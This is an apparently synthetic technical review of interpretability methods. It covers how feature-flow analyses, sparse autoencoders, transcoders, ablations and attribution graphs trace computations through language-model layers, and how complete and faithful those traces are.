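# Completeness and faithfulness of feature-flow analyses in neural networks

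## Features, pathways and what it means to account for a computation

Feature-flow analysis is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains neural networks by their internal parts. Analysts use it to study how a network arrives at its output. They start from a feature, a direction in the network's internal activations that tends to represent one concept, and trace which earlier features it comes from and which later features it leads to. These features form a pathway through the layers. An obvious test of the pathway is to remove an earlier feature and check whether the later one disappears.

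In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) usually had to remove every earlier feature they had traced as a source of a later one before the later one switched off. Even then, in many cases, the later feature was as likely to stay active as to switch off. They took this as a sign that their method misses some causes. How much of a computation a traced pathway accounts for depends on how a transformer layer works, what a feature is, and what it means to remove one.

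### Inside a transformer layer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part) then processes each token's vector separately. If h is the vector that enters the layer, the two steps are, in a simplified form of the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use:

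h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

These equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (setting negative entries to zero, for instance), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long list are the layer's neurons.

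In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the residual stream as a running sum. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A feature in layer 20 may therefore draw on any earlier attention or MLP block and, through attention, on other tokens. A pathway that includes only one source per layer leaves most of these routes unexamined.

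The sum also lets an analyst divide a vector exactly into the contributions of the blocks that produced it. These contributions add up to the vector regardless of how later layers use them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) calls its own exact decomposition an accounting identity, which does not test whether the named parts produce the behaviour; that test requires an intervention.

### Neurons, features and dictionaries

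Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity, which makes them awkward units for tracing a computation. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap slightly and each neuron takes part in many of them. Barez and colleagues still count this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. A simpler reason to look for directions in the residual stream is that no operation there singles out any coordinate. One could rotate all the coordinates and keep the same computation, so a single coordinate need not be meaningful.

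A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions. It rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vectors b_enc and b_dec; σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most entries of z at zero. The entries of z are the feature activations, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is the fixed offset b_dec plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. The training objective penalises both the difference between ĥ and h and the use of many features at once. In the main experiments of Laptev and colleagues, the dictionary has about 16,000 features for a residual stream of 2,304 numbers.

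The SAE's reconstruction ĥ never matches the activation h exactly. The difference h − ĥ, called the reconstruction error, is the part of the activation that the learned features fail to describe. The network computes with h, so a pathway that consists only of SAE features omits any useful information in the error. The dictionary is also not unique. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features are the same.

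A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Its features therefore describe a step of computation rather than the contents of one vector, as an SAE's features do. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

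The case for learned features inside MLP blocks has recently weakened. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that carry out a given behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement task. Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as the "neurons". Using the MLP's hidden activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method of scoring importance, about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores, which closed the gap with SAE features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that in Gemma 3 4B, a small selection of neurons followed by one trained linear map matched the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output vector less well. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems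 not to affect the model's behaviour.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that this held for about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata had been able to interpret only 1.7 percent of that model's neurons. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes an estimate of roughly 90 percent for the newer Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. An analyst tracing a computation through MLP blocks can now choose between neurons and directions as the unit to follow. The finding changes less for the residual stream, where the coordinates have no privileged meaning and directions remain the unit to follow.

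### Removing a part: three kinds of ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution while the rest of the network keeps running. Later layers still need a value in its place, and each kind of ablation supplies a different one. Zero ablation supplies zero, mean ablation supplies the part's average value over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation supplies the part's value on one other input.

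An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A downstream feature's input is half the activation of an upstream feature plus 2 units from everything else. Its activation is that input minus a threshold of 3, or zero if the result is negative. The upstream feature's activation is 6 on the prompt under study and 7, 4 and 1 on three reference prompts. Its average on the reference prompts is 4.

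| Run | Upstream value | Downstream activation |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 6 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 1 |
| Resample ablation, prompt with value 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Resample ablation, prompt with value 7 | 7 | 2.5 |

Under zero ablation, the downstream feature appears to depend entirely on the upstream one. Under mean ablation, it stays active at half strength, and one of the resampled values makes it stronger. These results are all correct, but each measures the effect of a slightly different change. If the other sources supplied 4 units instead of 2, they would be enough to carry the downstream feature over its threshold, and it would stay active under zero ablation with an activation of 1.

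Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) faced this choice in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which gave the field its first definitions of faithfulness and completeness for circuits. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average activation as a constant. They therefore used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept a useful clue, the repeated name, because every one of those sentences contains one. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so the set determines what the test can detect.

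Later work confirms that these decisions affect the results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that the same circuit's faithfulness score is sensitive to the ablation method. For example, Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole units. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a poorly matched reference shifted results in either direction by up to one nat (a unit of log-probability, equal to a factor of about 2.7 in probability).

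### Faithfulness, completeness and mechanistic faithfulness

A pathway is faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour on its own. To test this, the analyst ablates everything outside the pathway and compares the output with that of the intact network. A pathway is complete if it contains everything that contributes to the behaviour. To test this, the analyst ablates the pathway, after which none of the behaviour should remain. Mechanistic faithfulness is stricter than either, because it requires the steps in the analyst's account to be the steps that the network performs. A disturbance at any point in the account must therefore have the same consequences as the same disturbance in the network.

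Redundancy alone can make a faithful account incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits that run in parallel, where the network succeeds if at least one of them does. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself, so an account of only one is faithful, but it is incomplete because it omits the other. Ablating the circuit it describes leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the other circuit still produces it.

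"Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention block. The circuit retained 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Some of its heads, the "name movers", copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the preference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. A simpler circuit without these backup heads was about as faithful as the full one. Its gaps became clear only when the researchers removed further groups of heads from both the circuit and the model and compared the results.

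An incomplete set of components can also outperform the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identifies 189 heads that, on their own, did better on the task than the intact model, probably because some of the omitted heads make the right answer less likely. Those heads still contribute to the model's behaviour, so an account that omits them overstates how well the model performs.

An account of a computation can be mechanistically unfaithful even when it leaves nothing out. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same ordered list, so you can't tell from the list which one ran. The problem grew with the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, so a poor description makes the computation hard to understand but doesn't misstate it. A transcoder replaces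 the computation itself and can compute the right output by a different method, which may then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that transcoders may learn a different internal structure from the MLP blocks they imitate, because they are much wider and can represent functions that the blocks cannot. Matching the blocks' outputs cannot rule this out, since two mechanisms that agree on every test count as equally faithful, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

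A transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the network's, because the transcoder has to match the network's activations after each step. Olah notes that two sorting programs with identical memory after every operation would probably be the same program. Interventions can also help reveal a wrong account. An analyst can use the transcoder to predict the effect of a change, then make that change in the original network. If the account is wrong, the predicted effects will tend not to appear.

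### Three claims an analyst may make

"These are the sources of this feature" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim an account can make is that a given feature contributes to the computation. A single ablation with a clear effect supports this claim, at least for the inputs and replacement value tested. A feature may still contribute even if ablating it has no clear effect. For example, the name mover heads do most of the copying in the intact model, but ablating them hardly changes the output.

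A stronger claim is that the traced features are sufficient. Faithfulness tests evaluate this claim, and partial success is normal. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

The claim that nothing else contributes is harder to establish, because it covers everything the analyst did not trace, including features that the tracing method ranked too low, information from other tokens, the reconstruction error, and parts that act only when others fail. No single ablation covers all of these, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Just 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. More readable neurons would not remove the difficulty. Hindustan Times reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reacting to Cammarata's essay, worries that one may understand part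 of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron with a harmless meaning could serve a harmful purpose in combination with another.

Many uses of feature-flow analysis do not require this last claim. Laptev and colleagues used their pathways to steer text away from scientific topics by weakening the relevant features in several layers. Steering requires only that the features contribute, and the generated text shows whether the intervention worked.

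Showing that a model lacks a capability, or does not use certain information, requires a complete account of its computation. Barez and colleagues include verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that need mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Suppose a bank says that its credit model does not use applicants' ethnicity. An analyst traces the decisions back to features for income and repayment history, ablates everything else, and finds that the decisions on the test cases barely change. Income and repayment history evidently suffice for those cases, but ethnicity could still influence the intact model through a feature for the applicant's neighbourhood that fell below the tracing threshold, or through the part of the activation that no feature describes.

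## Tracing a feature through the layers by comparing directions

Laptev and colleagues trace a feature by comparing its direction with the directions of earlier features. A layer adds to the residual stream and does not rotate it, so a feature that existed before the layer should keep its direction afterwards. If the layer created the feature, the layer's attention or MLP block must have added something along that direction. An analyst can therefore look for the direction in the residual stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. This requires only the SAE weights, without running the language model on any text.

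### The procedure

The method requires an SAE at four points of each layer L: the residual stream before the layer (R_L−1), the attention output (A), the MLP output (M) and the residual stream after the layer (R_L). The analyst picks a feature from the SAE at R_L and takes its decoder vector f (its column of W_dec), scaled to length 1. For each of the other points, P, the analyst then computes

s(P) = max_k f · W_dec,k(P)

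Here W_dec,k(P) is the direction of the k-th feature in the dictionary at P, also of length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The score s(P) is the similarity of the best match at P, and the feature with that score becomes the predecessor at P. Writing s(R) for the score at R_L−1, Laptev and colleagues distinguish four cases:

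| s(R) | s(M) and s(A) | Likely origin of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Translated: it existed before the layer and passed through |
| High | At least one high | Processed: a block modified an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn: a block created it |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by similarity alone |

The boundary between high and low cosine similarity differs from layer to layer, and no general value exists. Random directions give a rough lower bound. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the model in the main experiments, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02, and the best match among 16,000 random candidates reaches about 0.08. Real dictionaries are not random, so meaningless matches can score above 0.08.

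All the dictionaries must describe vectors in the same space. The attention SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, do not meet this condition because they describe an intermediate vector of 2,048 numbers. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own SAEs on the attention outputs, which later complicated their results.

To follow the feature further back, the analyst repeats the search from the matched feature at R_L−1, then from that feature's match, and so on down to layer 0. Searching forward extends the chain to the last layer. The result is a flow graph, a chain of residual-stream features with the matching MLP and attention features attached at each layer. Each step compares only neighbouring layers, because meanings change too much across many layers to compare features directly.

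A best match always exists, however poor, so the analyst has to decide where to cut the chain. For some of their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut the graph wherever s(R) fell below 0.5 and dropped MLP and attention matches below 0.15.

### Two flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues' main example starts from feature 14548 in the residual stream after layer 24 (24/res/14548). Neuronpedia, a public website with machine-written descriptions of features, says it responds to terms about particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. From layer 24 back to layer 7, nearly all the matching residual features have descriptions that concern particle physics. In earlier layers the descriptions vary more: dark matter detection in layer 6, mathematical notation in layer 5, survey data in layer 2. The closest match available in layer 0 is a feature for neglect or care in family relationships,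 which is unlikely to be a source of the particle physics feature.

The MLP seems to contribute at two layers. Feature 7/res/16335, which concerns measurements in particle physics, scores 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and classification, but only 0.3 with the dark matter feature in the layer before. Feature 17/res/8130 concerns gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces. It scores 0.79 with an MLP feature about gauge theories and 0.48 with the preceding residual feature, which concerns particle physics experiments. Laptev and colleagues regard both as processed features. They interpret the MLP as adding the theme of measurement at layer 7 and a more theoretical theme at layer 17, while particle physics remains the core throughout.

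This interpretation depends on the thresholds. If 0.3 counts as low, the layer 7 feature is newborn, and the dark matter feature is not one of its sources. With the cut-off of 0.5 from the steering experiments, the backward chain would end at layer 17, and the same scores would suggest that the concept starts there instead of developing over most of the network.

A second graph starts from 12/res/14455, a feature for mentions of London. Its matches in the first half of the model concern fashion, and those in layers 17 and 18 concern conferences. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) steered Gemma 2 2B towards the topic of London by adding a vector to its residual stream. At very high strength, the model wrote only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. Laptev and colleagues connect this result with their graph and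 conclude that the London feature still contains the meaning of its predecessors, and that flow graphs can explain such side effects of steering.

The evidence for this is weak. Chalnev and colleagues got the mentions of fashion shows by using a vector computed to make the target feature more active in the text the model went on to write. The feature's decoder vector produced no mentions of London, even at high strength. The flow graph follows the decoder vector, so it traces a direction that did not cause the effect it is supposed to explain. A model pushed hard towards London might also mention fashion shows simply because the two are associated. Predicting a side effect from a flow graph before anyone had observed it would be more convincing.

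### Do matching features occur together?

Two features can have similar directions and still respond to different texts. Laptev and colleagues therefore checked their matches against activations in Gemma 2 2B. They drew 250 samples from each of four datasets (general web text, short synthetic stories, mathematical text and Python code) and picked five random tokens from each sample, for a total of 5,000 tokens. For every active residual feature at every layer, they recorded which of its three predecessors were active on the same token. This gives eight origin groups. "From RES", "From MLP" and "From ATT" contain features with only one active predecessor, four groups cover the combinations, and "From nowhere" contains features with none.

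If similar directions are a good guide to a feature's origin, scores should differ between the groups. Features in "From MLP", for example, should have a higher s(M) than features in "From RES". The team compared every pair of groups, for each layer and dataset, with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than those in the other, and found that the groups did differ. Between "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT", s(A) differed significantly in all tests, as expected, because the attention predecessor is active in only one of the two groups. However, s(R) and s(M) also differed significantly in 67 and 72 percent of tests, although the residual and MLP predecessors have the same status in both groups. The scores are therefore related to co-activation but don't cleanly separate the groups. With so many activations, even small differences are statistically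 significant.

The largest group was "From nowhere", active features for which the procedure found no active source. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features become active sporadically, or that the matching was wrong.

The distribution of groups also varied with depth. "From nowhere" and "From RES" dominated in layers 0 to 5, and the distribution was fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, "From RES" grew, while "From MLP" rose briefly at layer 18 and then declined. This suggests that the last layers create fewer new features and mostly pass on existing ones.

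The same feature can also belong to different groups in different contexts. Features that were "From ATT" on one token had a 45 percent chance of appearing in "From RES & ATT". A flow graph depends only on weights, so it is the same for every text and cannot show which of its routes a particular text uses. Using the five best matches at each point instead of only the best one gave many more features several active sources, most often a residual one together with an MLP one, so some features that seem to have a single origin may have several.

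Laptev and colleagues repeated the analysis with Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The layers again fell into three stretches (0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31), and "From RES" again increased towards the end. The scores separated the groups slightly less well than in Gemma. The largest difference was that groups with an active attention predecessor were rare in Gemma but prominent in Llama, where the groups were also more even in size.

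The team suspects that its own attention SAEs for Gemma were not trained well enough, and that the Llama results are more accurate. If so, some of Gemma's "From nowhere" features may have come from attention, along directions missing from the attention dictionary. An analyst whose flow graph shows little contribution from attention should first check how well the attention SAE reconstructs the block's output.

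### Other ways to match features

The method extends earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired each feature in one layer with exactly one feature in another, choosing the pairing that minimised the total squared difference between the weights of paired features. They first multiplied each decoder direction by the feature's activation threshold to account for how strong the features typically are. They then asked a language model whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers of Gemma 2 2B. The share began to rise after layer 10, and from there features resembled their matches for about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to the dictionaries, which differed widely in how many features were active at once.

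One-to-one pairing cannot represent a feature that splits in two or a pair that merges, and it assigns a partner even to a feature that the layer has just created. The authors acknowledged that some features do not match this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found a related problem when pairing two SAEs trained on the same data. When a feature was not paired with its nearest match, that match was already paired with another feature. Choosing the nearest match for each feature independently avoids this problem. In a test by Laptev and colleagues, it also predicted the residual stream after layer 15 from features at layer 14 better than one-to-one pairing did.

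An alternative is to compare when features are active. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) recorded activations in GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens and computed four measures for pairs of features in adjacent layers. Two were general measures of correlation and overlap. The others were necessity, which is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is, and sufficiency, which is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is. Necessity and sufficiency can reveal combinations of features. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless layer 1 features for the Baltic region and for place names were both active.

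Correlation can also mislead, because two features may be active together due to a common cause. Balcells and colleagues ablated earlier features and found that correlation only weakly predicted the size of the effect. They had also tried decoder similarity but dropped it after unpromising early results. They worried that the organisation of the residual stream might change between layers, and that weights alone leave out the data passing through the model.

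Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed on only if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 percent did in the later layers. Laptev and colleagues, by contrast, found that features with an active residual predecessor became more common in the later layers. The models, dictionaries and criteria all differ, so the results need not conflict. How many features count as new in a layer depends on the criterion for a match.

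#### Training features to correspond

All these methods match dictionaries trained separately for each layer. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) instead train the dictionaries so that their features correspond. At each layer, an encoder converts the residual stream into a few active features, and a decoder uses them to predict the residual stream one layer later. The next layer's encoder converts this prediction into features, and training penalises the difference between these and the features the same encoder computes from the real residual stream. Training starts at the last layer, where the features have to preserve the model's output, and works backwards one layer at a time.

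To measure correspondence, Kaneko and colleagues multiply the encoder of one layer by the decoder of the layer before:

M = W_enc(t+1) · W_dec(t)

The entry in row j and column i estimates how strongly feature i at layer t influences feature j at layer t+1. If a feature has clear successors, a few entries in its column should contain most of the column's total weight. In GPT-2 Large, the five largest entries contained 54.5 percent of the weight on average with the new method, compared with 23.1 percent for ordinary SAEs and 37.4 percent for the best of seven alternatives. The new method also had the highest concentration in the seven other models tested.

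These links were chained across several layers of GPT-2 Large. A feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor. Even for the positive-evaluation feature, the strongest successor received only 27 to 31 percent of the weight at each step. Much of the remaining weight may go to features that are rarely active at the same time, but a chain of strongest successors omits all of it.

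Kaneko and colleagues warn that their correspondence scores are partly coupled to the training objective. They trained each layer's features to predict the next layer's, so high scores show that training worked, not that the features are interpretable. They rely mainly on interventions for independent evidence. As a control, they also trained an unconstrained map directly from one layer's features to the next. Averaged over the eight models, this map put 76.6 percent of the weight in the top five entries, compared with 53.7 percent for the full method. But it explained only 31 percent of the variance in the next layer's feature scores, measured before active features were selected. Leaving the residual stream unchanged explained 32 percent, and the full method explained 59 percent. High concentration is therefore easy to produce without capturing what happens between layers. Because the residual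 stream changes slowly, leaving it unchanged achieves more than half of the full method's predictive success.

Training for correspondence may also make a pathway less complete, even as it makes the chain cleaner. The method lowers the limit on active features per token from 64 in its first phase to 32 in its second, which may suppress features that help little in predicting the next layer. As the authors note, this does not show that every discarded feature is irrelevant to the output.

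### What similar directions cannot detect

No general rule connects a feature's direction with its activity. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove this for two SAEs at the same point in a network. Two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, a feature that responds to a city's name in news reports and another that responds to the same name in novels may write the same direction, but never on the same token. Features with perpendicular directions can also have the same effect on the output if later layers map both directions to the same result. The proofs concern a single location, but comparing different layers removes none of these possibilities.

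In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) directly tested how often similarity fails in practice. They studied one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and looked for triples in which a residual feature before the layer and an MLP feature within it together predicted a residual feature after it. They then removed the MLP feature's contribution and called the effect strong if the later feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of 262,735 such triples, 38,125 showed a strong effect. In 88.0 percent of these, neither source feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later feature, and in 62.1 percent neither reached 0.4.

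When the MLP feature's cosine similarity with the later feature was at least 0.7, however, the effect was strong in 70.2 percent of cases, compared with 14.5 percent overall. A high score is therefore good evidence that a source contributes, but a low score is weak evidence against it. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, limited to the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, both sources fell below 0.7 in 53.6 percent of the strong cases. These figures do not directly measure how much a flow graph misses, because Laptev and colleagues keep the best match even when its score is low.

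One reason for the misses is that an MLP can combine features nonlinearly. For example, a neuron might become active only when the features for "river" and "bank" are both present, and then write a direction for "riverside" that need not resemble either of theirs. Comparing directions can show that the MLP wrote "riverside", but not which features caused it to, so a flow graph can include the last step of a route and miss the one before it. Droste and colleagues found signs of such two-step routes. In most of their strong cases, the residual feature's direction was nearly perpendicular to the later feature's. In a smaller experiment, however, removing a residual feature strongly changed the associated MLP feature in 91.9 percent of 4,096 high-ranking pairs.

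Many small contributions are also hard to detect. If n perpendicular directions of equal strength add up to f, each has a cosine of 1/√n with f, which is 0.5 for four sources, 0.25 for sixteen and 0.1 for a hundred. Sixteen sources could therefore fully account for a feature without any of them scoring above 0.25, the threshold that Laptev and colleagues used for MLP features in the particle physics graph. The search would keep only one of the sixteen. It also ignores negative cosines, so sources that suppress a feature never appear in the graph, even when one layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote.

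Comparing directions can also fail to trace information that comes from other tokens. In the sentences about Mary and John, attention heads copy "Mary" from an early token to the last one. A match in the attention output at the last token can show that the direction for "Mary" arrived there, but not which token it came from or which feature represented it at that earlier token. An attention head multiplies what it reads by matrices before writing the result, so the original feature may point in a very different direction. Laptev and colleagues mention interactions between tokens among the causes their method may miss.

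Finally, the method compares what features write, whereas the activation of a later feature depends on what it reads. What it reads is set by w, the feature's row of W_enc, and not by the decoder vector f. Take a case with two dimensions, where f = (1, 0) and w = (1, −1):

| Source direction | Cosine with f | Effect on the feature's input (w · d) |
|---|---|---|
| d = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| d = (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 1.4 |

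Matching by decoder similarity selects the first source, although the second contributes seven times as much per unit of activation. Encoder and decoder directions can differ considerably in real dictionaries. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studied SAEs for text embeddings, reports an average cosine of 0.57 between the two. The difference was larger for features that resembled other features, probably because the encoder has to distinguish between them.

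A feature's effect can also differ from what activates it. Chalnev and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Adding the feature's decoder vector to the residual stream made the model write the digits of years. This effect is hard to predict from a description based on the texts that activate the feature.

Kaneko and colleagues use a matrix M that multiplies decoder directions by encoder directions, which avoids confusing writing with reading. But M omits the encoder's bias and the selection of active features, which changes with every input. Its entries describe how strongly one feature could influence another, rather than how strongly it actually does on a given text.

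## Tracing a pathway by attribution

Attribution measures how strongly one feature influences another on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines these measurements into an attribution graph, which connects the words of a prompt to the model's next token through the features active in between. The Anthropic team applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group from five organisations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, later replicated and extended it.

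In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to features that promote "DAG" as a whole, and then to the output.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

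An MLP block is nonlinear, so its output is not a simple sum of the effects of its inputs. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

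Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP output. The rows of W_enc,ℓ are the directions that the features read, and the columns of W_dec,k→ℓ are the directions that the features of layer k write at layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the true MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for using many features.

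A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens paths because its features can write to several layers. Models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features at layer 1. A shorter path is easier to read, and a feature missing from a dictionary is less likely to break it. However, the CLT may skip steps that the model takes.

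The replacement model substitutes the CLT for all the MLP blocks. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. With this CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 percent of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. It was also demanding because each layer of the replacement model works with activations that the earlier layers have already distorted, so errors compound.

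The replacement model's output differs from the original's half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore modify the replacement model for each prompt, producing a local replacement model. They add the CLT's reconstruction error back at every layer and token, as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. The attention patterns determine how much each token draws on the others.

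The activations and outputs now match the original model's exactly. This is true by construction, however poor the CLT is, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The construction is meant to make the direct effects between features linear, so that each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions.

### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer), the active features, the error nodes, and the output logits (the scores that determine the probability of each next token). An error node represents the part of one layer's MLP output at one token that the CLT failed to reconstruct. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the value

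A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t, where ℓ runs from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, t | The source and target features, each at a particular token |
| a_s | The activation of the source on this prompt |
| w(s→t) | The direct effect on the target's input per unit of source activation |
| ℓ_s, ℓ_t | The layers at which the source and the target read the residual stream |
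| d_s,ℓ | The direction that the source writes at layer ℓ (its decoder vector for that layer) |
| e_t | The direction that the target reads (its encoder vector) |
| J_ℓ | A matrix for all direct routes from the source's token at layer ℓ to the target's token at layer ℓ_t |

The superscript ᵀ turns a column vector into a row, so each term of the sum is a single number. The matrix J_ℓ adds up the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. A vector that stays in the residual stream passes through a layer unchanged. An attention head that moves a vector to another token multiplies it by the head's frozen attention weight and by a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. If source and target are on the same token and no attention head connects them, J_ℓ only applies the frozen normalisation. The weight is then the dot product of the target's encoder vector with everything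 the source has written so far. This weight accounts for what the later feature reads, unlike a comparison of two decoder vectors.

All the edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, the value to which JumpReLU applies the threshold. Edges from embeddings and error nodes use the same formula, except that the embedding or error vector replaces the activation and decoder vectors. Error nodes have no incoming edges.

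The activation a_s is as important as the weight. Ameisen and colleagues also computed weights from the decoder and encoder vectors alone, without a prompt, and found many strong connections between apparently unrelated features. A considerable share of the largest positive weights linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Such connections probably never affect the model's behaviour. They disappear in an attribution graph because a feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing.

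Averaging over many prompts, with more weight on pairs of features that are active together, also removes much of this interference. The average shows which features generally drive which others, but it misses inhibition, because a feature that always prevents another from becoming active is never active together with it.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 2.0, made up as follows:

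| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Earlier features | 1.2 |
| Token embeddings | 0.3 |
| Error nodes | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The 1.2 could come from a single upstream feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4. Features and embeddings together supply 1.5 of the 2.0, so the graph explains 75 percent of the target feature's input. The other 25 percent comes from error nodes.

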